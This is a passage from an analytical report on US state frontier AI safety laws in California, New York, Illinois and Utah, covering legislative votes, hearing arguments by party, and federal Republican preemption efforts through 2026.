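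The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 24 and the House passed it 110 to 0 three days later, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology website. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) confirms that the House was unanimous and the Senate nearly so. These totals set tight limits on the party split:

- Senate: Democrats hold 40 of the 59 seats, so at least 12 of the 19 Republicans voted yes. The party gap was at most 29 points among votes cast and 37 among all members.
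- House: Democrats hold 78 of the 118 seats, so at least 32 of the 40 Republicans voted yes. The gap was zero among votes cast and at most 20 points among all members.

These yes votes are stronger evidence of support than those in New York's Senate, which counts a silent member as voting yes. Illinois, like California, requires a majority of all members to pass a bill, so a doubtful Republican could have withheld support by not voting. At most eight Republicans in the Illinois House did so.

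The vote came five months after Trump's executive order against state AI laws and three months after the Utah memo, so any Republican who followed the subject knew where the White House stood. The Republicans who backed SB 315 also can't have done so because its requirements were light, since it was stricter than SB 53, which most California Republicans had declined to support.

One likely reason is that the industry had stopped fighting. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, an organization that represents startups, reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. OpenAI reasoned that a few large states could set a standard that the rest of the market would follow. The California law already imposed most of the bill's duties on the same companies, so a third state's version added little beyond the audits. A Republican who usually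 listens to business would have heard much less alarm than California's Republicans did in 2024.

Which party controls the agenda also matters. In Illinois, Democratic leaders decided whether SB 315 reached the floor, and the White House had no influence over them. Republicans there could vote yes knowing the bill would pass regardless. In Utah, the White House needed to persuade only a few Republican leaders not to schedule a vote. Ordinary Republican legislators in the two states may therefore have held similar views despite the different outcomes.

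SB 315's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, gave much the same reason for it as Zachary had for his Tennessee bill. "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," she said at the signing, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the US AI market.

### Other bills in Illinois and elsewhere

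Illinois legislators had filed several competing frontier bills before SB 315 passed. None of the other bills on IAPP's March list, in Illinois or elsewhere, had become a frontier safety law by July, when Illinois became the third state to enact one.

| Bill | What it contained | Recorded stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3261 / HB 4705 | Catastrophic risk and a child protection plan; outside audits | Active in March |
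| Illinois SB 3312, HB 4799 | The California model, with incident information given to the attorney general exempt from public records requests | Active in March |
| Illinois HB 3506 | Duties on developers of foundation or frontier models | Active in March |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Reproduces the California text | Active in March |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Catastrophic risk and a child protection plan | Active in March |
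| Connecticut SB 5 | A 97-page bill on employment, chatbots and social media, with a part on frontier AI | Passed the Senate; before the House in April |
| Vermont H.341 | Foundation models, generative AI and automated decisions together | Active in March |
| Virginia HB 713 / SB 365 | One kind of duty on developers of foundation or frontier models | Active in March |

Another Illinois proposal, SB 3444, instead made legal consequences depend on whether a developer had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing a model, and issued a transparency report at release.

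Nebraska's bill doesn't help compare the parties because the state's single-chamber legislature is officially nonpartisan. Even a full roll call on Connecticut's SB 5, by the Democratic senator James Maroney, would be a poor test of the parties' positions on frontier AI safety. AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026) describes a bill covering many subjects, including hiring software and teenagers' use of social media, and legislators could have voted for or against it because of those provisions.

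### Child safety and Republican support

Four bills in 2026 addressed both catastrophic risk and child safety: HB 286 in Utah, HB 1898 in Tennessee, LB 1083 in Nebraska and SB 3261 in Illinois. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) described this combination in February. Two of the four bills had Republican sponsors, so the combination may have made frontier regulation acceptable to those sponsors.

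The best support for this idea comes from Utah. Fiefia centered his case on Adam Raine's death, but a single death would have fallen far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, so only the child protection plan addressed it. Most people who testified for HB 286 came from parents' and children's groups. Members who voted yes after that hearing may have supported the children's half of the bill and accepted the rest. The House voted 68 to 1 for Fiefia's chatbot bill, which shows how willing Utah Republicans were to regulate AI for children's sake.

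But Lightner's Michigan bill had no child protection plan when she proposed it. At least 44 Illinois Republicans voted for SB 315, which lawmakers modeled on the California and New York laws, which have none either. Child safety can't have been necessary for Republican support, though it may have made that support easier to win where Republicans run the legislature.

Combining child safety and frontier safety in the Utah bill also gave opponents of either part a reason to oppose the whole bill. TechNet argued that the bill confused two different problems, since harm to children depends on how a company designs a whole product, while frontier safety rules concern the abilities of the underlying model. But the bill had separate definitions and required separate plans for the two, so the claim that combining them made it unworkable seems exaggerated.

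The White House memo rejected all of HB 286 without mentioning children, although Trump's executive order had listed child safety as an exception to its campaign against state AI laws. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, defended the states' right to regulate, but on narrower grounds than the bill's. He said in February that developing models to compete with China was one thing, but "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state" he would get involved. This argument did not cover the half of the bill that dealt with catastrophic risk. By September 2026 he had moved closer to that half, calling for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, according to the Salt Lake Tribune, which published Banta's (2026) account of the state's AI policy, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*.

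## What do legislators say about catastrophic risk in debate?

In three California hearings on frontier safety bills, no legislator from either party denied that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Members argued about what the bills would cost, whether they would work and whether the state should wait. Republicans asked skeptical questions, but a Democrat asked some of the hardest ones. Hardly anyone talked about humans losing control of AI.

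Two of the hearings were on SB 1047, in June and July 2024, and the third was on SB 53, in September 2025. The hearings, a Senate floor session and a Republican's remarks on the Assembly floor show which arguments legislators used, but not how often each party makes them, because they are selected debates from California alone. They don't include the New York Assembly's debate on the RAISE Act. In New York's Senate, only the sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, spoke, so the Republicans who voted yes gave no reasons.

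| Argument | Democratic legislators | Republican legislators | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could help cause mass casualties or cripple infrastructure | Wiener, Bauer-Kahan | Dixon, agreeing with Wiener's examples | Supporters |
| AI could end humanity | – | Dixon, in a question | – |
| A model could escape human control | – | – | – |
| Other dangerous products have safety rules | Wiener | – | Opponents, drawing the opposite lesson |
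| Companies can't be left to police themselves | Wiener, Connolly | Mathis | Supporters |
| The bill could harm innovation | Irwin, in a question | Dixon, Joe Patterson | Opponents |
| China would gain | – | – | One opponent |
| Washington should handle it | – | – | California Chamber of Commerce |

### The dangers they named

When Scott Wiener presented SB 1047 to the full Senate on May 21, 2024, he warned of "severe consequences" if developers failed to take precautions but didn't name any disaster that the bill might prevent, according to CalMatters' transcript of the session. He spent the rest of a short speech on testing, innovation and a public computing cluster. No other senator asked to speak, and the Senate passed the bill.

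Republican senators Brian Dahle and Kelly Seyarto spoke at length that evening against a Democratic bill on staffing at self-checkout stands, even though the Senate was trying to get through 110 bills in a day. "We're collapsing the economy with this kind of legislation," Seyarto said. Dahle also attacked a bill that would have made manufacturers pay for disposing of household chemicals. Both men complained that such laws raise prices for ordinary Californians. SB 1047 would have exposed a few AI companies to much larger fines, but neither man objected to it. This may be because it had no obvious effect on grocery prices.

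Wiener was more specific in committee. He said at the June 18 hearing that the bill was about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and about harm exceeding $500 million, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Ari Kagan, a startup founder who testified for one of the bill's sponsors, spoke of an AI system knocking out California's electric grid or causing another pandemic. He said current models posed no such risk but the next generation might.

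These descriptions left out the bill's rules for models that act with little human oversight. Members and witnesses discussed the shutdown requirement several times, but always as a burden, and nobody explained why a developer might need to shut a model down. The California Chamber of Commerce called the requirement impossible to meet. Wiener and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the committee, assured open-source developers that it wouldn't apply to models they no longer controlled.

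For its June hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had a staff analysis that opens with a letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies, warning of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". No one at the hearing mentioned this risk. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, did not mention it either when he testified for the bill in July. He talked about testing, security and the companies' incentives.

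Diane Dixon, a Republican, was the only legislator to raise the possibility of human extinction. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the transcript of the September 11 hearing on SB 53, shows her asking Wiener for the worst case and what could "destroy the human race". Wiener answered with weapons, attacks on banks and the power grid, and large-scale cybercrime. He spoke of "models that want to create" such weapons, which could suggest a model acting on its own, but he didn't pursue the idea. He used "rogue" only for people who ignore the law, although SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control among the dangers it covers.

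Wiener probably had tactical reasons for leaving out loss of control. In June 2024 he told the committee that the bill dealt with "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk". Legislators already understand weapons and blackouts, while a model that resists its makers takes longer to explain and is easier to mock. The omission also makes the votes on these bills very weak evidence of what either party thinks about loss of control, because a member who followed only the speeches could have voted for SB 53 without learning that the bill addressed it.

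### Whether to wait

In June 2024, Bauer-Kahan said nobody had told her directly that they disputed SB 1047's definition of critical harm. She saw a consensus that "these are things we don't want to happen". Everyone opposes a biological attack that kills thousands of people, but they disagree about how likely AI is to make one possible, and how soon.

The Republicans who spoke came close to accepting that the risk was real. Josh Hoover told Wiener that they would probably both agree there were "certainly some inherent risks with AI". Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, said, "I don't think what you're trying to accomplish is crazy," and added that something needed to happen. These were polite remarks to a colleague, and neither man said how large he thought the risk was, but they conceded more than they had to. Both later voted against the bill.

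Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, made the most direct challenge. She said many opponents thought the bill was premature because no one yet knew the risks, and asked Wiener, "What do you think the harm is in waiting?" She also asked whether the state could hire people with the right expertise, how long safety tests take, and whether Congress was working on something similar. She voted for the bill that day but against it on the floor in August.

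Wiener answered that legislators had waited to act on data privacy and social media until the damage was done. Patterson drew the opposite lesson, doubting that the internet would have developed as it did if California had regulated it early on the way it regulates technology now. Both have a point, because light regulation of the internet allowed both rapid growth and a good deal of harm. The comparison supports Wiener more if the harm can't be undone, since a legislature can still pass a privacy law after a decade of abuses but can't do much for the victims of an engineered pandemic.

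CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records testimony against SB 1047 at a July hearing from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has co-founded several technology companies. He said that the bill regulated hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests, and pointed out that nobody regulated cars in 1900. He argued that the state should first pay for research into how models behave and develop credible public benchmarks, and that competition would then push companies to do well on them. If companies still refused to test, he said, the state could require it.

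Damon Connolly, a Democrat, replied by asking, "do we wait for a catastrophe before regulating for safety?" Wiener added that huge numbers of people had died by the time the government regulated cars in the 1960s. Stoica's plan is reasonable if AI becomes dangerous gradually, as cars did, because regulators can learn from each failure, but it is much riskier if the first serious failure could be a disaster. Stoica's point about the tests is stronger, because a law that depends on tests won't work well if the tests are poor.

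The most dismissive remarks about the danger therefore came from an academic witness and, later that summer, from the Democratic members of Congress who called the bill's concerns hypothetical, rather than from Republican legislators.

### Cost, penalties and innovation

Opponents' main complaint was that SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. In July, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to making the designer of a powerful engine certify that no one could build a dangerous car with it. Wiener accepted the comparison but replied that makers of cars and planes do have to follow safety procedures when they design an engine, to reduce the risk of an accident rather than to promise that none will happen. In New York, Gounardes likewise compared AI safeguards to seat belts.

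Bennett's analogy overstated what the bill then required, which was "reasonable assurance" rather than a guarantee. But engineers know how engines fail and have standard tests for them, while developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and this difference favors her side.

Another witness against the bill, from a San Diego weather-forecasting company, said that regulating AI meant regulating mathematics. The witness worried that someone might use a forecast to pick a dry day for arson and that the company would be liable, but admitted that its current model was far too small for the bill to cover. The better argument was that the bill could hurt small companies indirectly, because they build products on large models and lose out if a large developer delays or withholds one.

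Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the only cost estimates at the June hearing. METR took no position on the bill. Painter said that tests for the abilities the bill described usually took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. That would add less than 10 percent to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train. These figures are evidence against the claim that testing is too expensive, but they don't cover lawyers, security or the risk of a lawsuit, which worried the companies more.

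Wiener called the bill "light touch" in both hearings. He said it required no license and didn't make developers automatically liable for harm. Patterson told him, "Nobody else has described it to me quite that way." Bauer-Kahan supported the bill but preferred to call it reasonable.

Patterson also found a weak point in Wiener's argument about liability. Wiener had argued that the bill's liability was much narrower than what companies already faced, because only the attorney general could sue under the bill, while anyone harmed by a model could try to sue under existing law. Patterson asked whether the bill would block those lawsuits, and Wiener said it wouldn't. The bill would therefore add a narrow liability to the existing one, so a company's total exposure could only grow. Wiener gave a better answer in July, saying that the bill would tell developers what the state expected of them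 and that testing would make the harms behind such lawsuits less likely.

By July, Patterson had settled on the view that testing models was a good idea but that the penalties might be "heavy handed" and drive investment away. He said companies had already committed to testing, and wondered whether the state could have them test their models and report back without such severe enforcement.

SB 53 did something close to that a year later, but Patterson did not vote either way on the Assembly floor. Either the penalties had not been his only concern or other factors mattered by then, such as the business groups' continued opposition.

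The June hearing also helps explain why no Republican voted on SB 1047 in that committee. Hoover and Patterson both attended and took part in the discussion. Patterson told Wiener that he wasn't saying he would oppose the bill, but that he hadn't had time to hear from everyone it affected. The committee had just rewritten much of it, and the day before, Patterson had seen people outside his office trying to work out what the amendments meant. Bauer-Kahan apologized for the short notice. At least in June, Patterson seems to have withheld his vote for the reason he gave.

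### Would the law reach the right people?

Dixon began the September 2025 hearing by asking how legislators could know that SB 53 would not stifle innovation. Wiener answered that a serious accident would provoke a much harsher public reaction, so basic precautions were in the industry's interest. Dixon then agreed that his examples of catastrophe were horrific, but asked whether the people who wanted to cause one would "even care about following the law".

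This argument, which is common against gun control, works less well against SB 53 because the bill puts duties on AI companies rather than on the terrorists who might use their models. Wiener said developers can design models to be harder to misuse. Bauer-Kahan added that dangerous people wouldn't report themselves but a worried employee at an AI company might come forward, which was the reason for the bill's whistleblower protections.

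Dixon then raised a harder objection, that a malicious developer might have less than $500 million in revenue and so stay "under the radar". Wiener conceded that someone could always break the law, and said the bill put lighter duties on small companies because they had fewer resources. His answer depends on dangerous models remaining very expensive to build. If they become cheap, a law that reserves its main duties for high-revenue companies will miss some of the developers who pose the greatest risk.

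Patterson asked the same day how California could reach companies that might not even do business in the state. Wiener replied that the law applied to anyone who did business there, and that as far as he knew all the large developers did. He had made the same point in 2024 to show that a company couldn't escape SB 1047 by moving to Miami. His answer covers companies that relocate but still do business in California, but not companies that do no business there, which Patterson had asked about.

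These were practical objections, and Dixon seems to have found the answers at least good enough not to oppose the bill. She voted for SB 53 on the Assembly floor the next day.

### Trusting the companies

Supporters of both bills relied heavily on promises the companies had already made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, most of the major AI developers had committed to testing their models for severe risks. Wiener told the June hearing that he was asking the companies only to do what they had said they would do. He added that nobody could know who would be running them in five years, or what pressure they would be under to make a profit. When Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill in August, he told KQED that the labs had "repeatedly and publicly committed" to testing for severe risks.

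Connolly pressed the opposition on the same point in July, asking whether the state should rely on voluntary commitments when the possible harms were catastrophic. Hendrycks argued that it shouldn't, saying that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and that safety staff had been leaving OpenAI.

Suspicion of large companies is more often associated with Democrats, but some Republicans shared it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes Devon Mathis, one of the two Republicans who voted for SB 1047 in the Assembly, as saying before the vote, "You have to put guardrails." He wanted to make sure developers would be "responsible players". In 2025 Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position on SB 53, and Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. Anthropic's representative had in fact told the committee a few minutes earlier that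 the company supported the bill.

If developers already do the testing they promised, a law requiring it would add little to their burden, but it would also change little. Wiener answered that the law would still bind developers if their promises lapsed. Kagan also argued that developers who keep voluntary promises fall behind careless competitors. This is probably the best reason to turn the promises into law, and it should appeal to legislators who dislike regulation but care about fair competition.

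### China and Washington

Stoica was the only speaker in the three hearings to bring up competition with China. He predicted that if SB 1047 passed, everyone would be using open-source models from overseas, probably from China, within a year. He said three of the six best open-source models were already Chinese, according to a ranking run by his research group. He also expected more Chinese doctoral students to go home, and other researchers to leave for Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. No legislator took up the point. Patterson came closest when he said he wanted California to keep attracting researchers like Stoica, who had come to Berkeley from elsewhere.

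Although Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the best open models are now Chinese. This suggests that California's rules were not the main obstacle to American open models, though it doesn't prove Stoica wrong about what the bill would have done.

Business argued that the federal government should act. In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) agreed that AI safety was important but said that the issue was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". Its lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, told the June hearing that California should wait to see the results of the federal work before adding to it, since companies might otherwise face conflicting standards. When Bauer-Kahan asked which federal rules were enforceable, Daylami didn't name any. Wiener said that there were none, and that critics had also attacked him for modeling parts of the bill on President Biden's executive order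 on AI.

No Republican in these hearings said that California should leave the matter to Congress. Patterson, the Republican vice chair, said he didn't know if Congress would ever get around to it. Wiener, the bill's Democratic author, had made much the same complaint in June 2024, when he said that Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s apart from its action against TikTok. Wiener also said that a uniform federal law would be ideal, and that Congress had the power to override California if it passed a reasonable one. He repeated this in 2025, adding that he was "not holding" his breath. On who should regulate, Wiener and Patterson were closer to each other than to the business groups.

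### How Republican sponsors made the case

Republican sponsors in other states shared some of Wiener's arguments. Doug Fiefia in Utah also pointed to promises the companies had already made, and Jason Zachary in Tennessee was just as unwilling to wait for Congress.

They differed more over child safety, which was central to both Republicans' case. Wiener mentioned it in passing in September 2025, when he told Dixon that models had tried to get children to kill themselves. He called this catastrophic for the family but said that it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". Child safety was Fiefia's main reason to act. The difference partly reflects the bills, since only Utah's required a child protection plan.

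California Democrats had their own theme, access to computing power. Both of Wiener's bills proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. Teri Olle, who testified for one of SB 53's sponsors, said that Stanford had about 300 of the specialized chips needed to develop large models and that Microsoft had 1.8 million. Bauer-Kahan said that sharing this power more widely would make AI both safer and more equitable. The claim about equity is easier to support than the one about safety, since more developers could also mean more people able to build something dangerous. CalCompute gave Democrats who cared little about catastrophes another reason to vote for the bill, much as child safety did for Republicans in Utah.

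## Why do federal Republicans call these laws blue-state overreach?

President Trump and his allies in Congress argue that a handful of Democratic states are writing AI rules for the whole country. "Blue state" is an accurate enough label for frontier safety laws, since Democrats control all three states that have one. But Republicans have used it most angrily when criticizing anti-discrimination rules and "woke AI", which have nothing to do with SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Federal Republicans more often object to frontier safety laws because they think that such rules should be national or that the danger is exaggerated. By September 2026, some of the Republicans who had tried to block state laws were drafting federal rules that resembled SB 53 or went further.

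### From a ban on state laws to a federal version of them

| Date | Federal measure | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws | States could not have enforced either for ten years | US Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Left both in force, but threatened lawsuits, funding cuts and a federal disclosure standard | No sign of a lawsuit or withheld money under the order by June 2026 |
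| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (House draft) | Would replace them with similar federal duties for three years | Released for comment |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Would set uniform national standards on the same subjects | Had not reached the House floor by mid-September |
| September 2026 | Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Would override state AI laws, to an unknown extent | No public text by mid-September |

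House Republicans put the moratorium into a large budget bill, which the House passed 215 to 214 in May 2025. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) says the moratorium would have preempted all state AI laws that weren't generally applicable and replaced them with "essentially nothing". SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills at the time, but both single out AI developers, so the moratorium would have made them unenforceable as soon as they became law.

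Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists, but she then abandoned it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. That result exaggerates how united senators were, because Cruz himself voted for removal after his deal collapsed.

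Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill later that year, and Trump turned to an executive order. In November, he had said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group (WLF, 2026). He signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on December 11.

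Trump told federal agencies to pressure the states because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list could lose some of their broadband money. He also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

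The disclosure standard is the part of the order most relevant to SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because those laws mainly require developers to publish plans and report incidents. It is doubtful that the FCC could impose the standard, because the agency regulates communications and Congress has never clearly given it power over AI developers.

Six months later, the White House had given no indication that it would sue a state or withhold money under the order, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The administration did go to court in August over a different kind of law, Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images. The Justice Department supports a challenge to the ban by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

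The White House also asked Congress to act, publishing a framework for legislation in March 2026. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* presents that framework as the template for the Great American AI Act, a House draft that followed in June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the draft. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them in releasing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

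Their draft uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53 for its main duties and nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. Bullock found that some of its transparency provisions copy California's almost word for word. The draft is also tougher, with fines of up to $1 million a day, where SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate, a judgment the Illinois law doesn't require of its auditors.

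Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, and would "preempt" California's law on training data and part of its law on labeling AI content. Roll Call points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. For three years, similar federal rules would replace the state's rules on developing models for a company covered by SB 53, though state attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules. The preemption would then expire unless Congress renewed it.

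People disagree about how many other state laws the draft would preempt. It covers any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, a phrase that no existing preemption law contains. On the narrowest reading Bullock describes, the draft would preempt only the three frontier safety laws and future laws like them. He thinks a court would probably read it more broadly, but that replacing state frontier laws with a strong federal one would otherwise be "a very reasonable compromise".

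In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

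The Senate's draft may be the most surprising, because Cruz, the moratorium's champion, has been negotiating it with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. SB 1047 could also have stopped a release, but SB 53 can't.

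The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but its text is not public, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much of SB 53 would survive. Although the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered their bill the most likely route to action in 2026.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January. Smith (2026) predicts in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has opposed preempting the states if the federal standard is too weak, but she hasn't ruled out a national rule, so a Democratic Congress could still displace SB 53.

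### Complaints about bias and complaints about safety

Federal Republicans often criticize all state AI laws together, which makes it hard to tell what they dislike about the frontier ones. When the moratorium deal collapsed in 2025, Cruz said its opponents included Governor Newsom and left-wing groups that wanted to use "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". He was complaining about rules against bias, but SB 53 doesn't regulate what a model says about politics, race or gender.

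Trump's order has the same emphasis. The only state law he named in it was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he argued might force models to give false answers. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require models to alter truthful answers, though frontier safety laws contain no such rules.

The administration kept pursuing that complaint after Colorado repealed the law that was its main target. A federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out the law, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

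Parts of the order do apply to frontier safety laws. One is the FCC standard. In another, Trump told the Commerce Department to identify laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A company could argue that requiring it to write and publish a safety plan is compelled speech. That argument is serious, but it is unrelated to "woke AI" and would apply equally to a Republican state's law.

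A leaked November 2025 draft of the order directly criticized SB 53 as a burdensome disclosure law based on speculation about catastrophe. The final order left that passage out, perhaps because the administration saw Colorado's law as the easier target, but the omission gave SB 53 no legal protection.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller rivals.

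SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large companies, so it is an unlikely way to hold back their smaller rivals, even though Anthropic supported it and large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Support for safety laws also explains little of the activity in the states, since very few of their AI bills in 2025 were about frontier safety.

Other Republicans have denied that the danger is serious. In September 2026, after new warnings from the industry, House Speaker Mike Johnson said fears that AI could wipe out humanity were overstated. He said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Anyone who accepts this view has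 no reason to want a frontier safety law at any level of government, in Republican or Democratic states.

### The case for one national rule

The better arguments for federal control hold even if the danger is real. AI companies sell the same model across the country and can't easily train a separate one for California. In the order, the Trump administration argued that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders" and so interfere with interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate.

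The overreach complaint is stronger as a policy argument than as a legal claim. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is unconstitutional just because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. California also has an ordinary reason to regulate companies that have their headquarters and many of their staff in the state.

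The patchwork argument is that a company may have to follow fifty sets of rules, which Trump's order describes as especially hard on start-ups. The argument is weak so far for frontier safety laws, because few start-ups train models large enough for these laws to cover and the three states' laws are very similar.

Even so, the laws have started to differ on reporting deadlines and audits. If ten more states each add their own requirements, companies will spend more on lawyers without making their models any safer.

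Trump and Johnson also warn that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Writing and publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so SB 53 can hardly have slowed the leading companies much. A law that delayed releases could do more damage. But the administration has itself judged that security can outweigh speed. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, according to Bullock. No state has used a frontier safety law to do anything comparable.

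The objection to one large state setting national policy is harder to answer, because supporters such as Hochul and OpenAI have welcomed the prospect of a few big states setting a common standard. A voter in Texas cannot vote for California's legislators but uses models that companies test and document under California's rules. That voter could reasonably resent this even while thinking the rules were good.

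Congress could fix this by passing its own law, which Wiener himself has called the ideal. The state legislators who wrote these laws mainly reply that Congress hasn't done so. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, dismissed Trump's order. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she told the Associated Press.

Their reply worked well against the moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them, but it is weaker against a federal law that covers the same risks. Bullock, who supports regulating these risks, argues that the federal government has far more expertise and money for the job than any state. xAI, for example, complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the House draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards.

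The remaining disagreement is about what states would give up in return. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current minimum "into a federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new dangers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that states would keep their power over how people use AI but lose it over how companies build it, the stage critics consider most important for safety. The three-year limit weakens Carson's objection, but three years is a long time in this field, and Congress could extend the ban.

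### Republicans who defended the states

Many Republicans outside the White House never accepted that state AI laws were a blue-state problem. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties, including Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, wrote to Congress opposing the proposed moratorium on such laws. A bipartisan group of 260 state legislators from all 50 states did the same in June. Later that month, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led 17 Republican governors in asking Senate and House leaders to drop the moratorium.

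Some members of Congress also objected. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the budget bill, then said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no. A no vote from her would have changed the result. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed the moratorium alongside Blackburn.

Some Republicans still objected when Trump revived the idea. In November 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called taking AI regulation away from the states "a subsidy to Big Tech". Governor Spencer Cox of Utah and the 51 Republican state legislators who signed the March 2026 letter to Trump also sided with the states.

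Most of these Republicans were defending laws closer to their own voters' concerns than SB 53. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations, and DeSantis was worried about children, censorship and the water and power that data centers use. These examples undermine the claim that only blue states want to regulate AI, but they don't show that Republicans wanted rules about catastrophes.

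Evidence for that comes from a few members of Congress who have backed such rules. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Roll Call reports that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is working with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. SB 1047 had a similar requirement. Even Tillis, the only senator to vote for keeping the moratorium, rejected Trump's description of AI danger as a hoax, though he wanted the industry to take the lead in writing any rules.

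Support for preemption doesn't split strictly along party lines either. Three House Democrats helped release the Great American AI Act, and Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats are doing on AI. Industry, labor and civil society groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

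### Did the argument change votes in the states?

State Republicans' support for frontier safety bills did not fall as the federal campaign grew, which suggests that the campaign did not turn them against the bills.

| State vote | Most recent federal action | Republican members voting yes |
|---|---|---|
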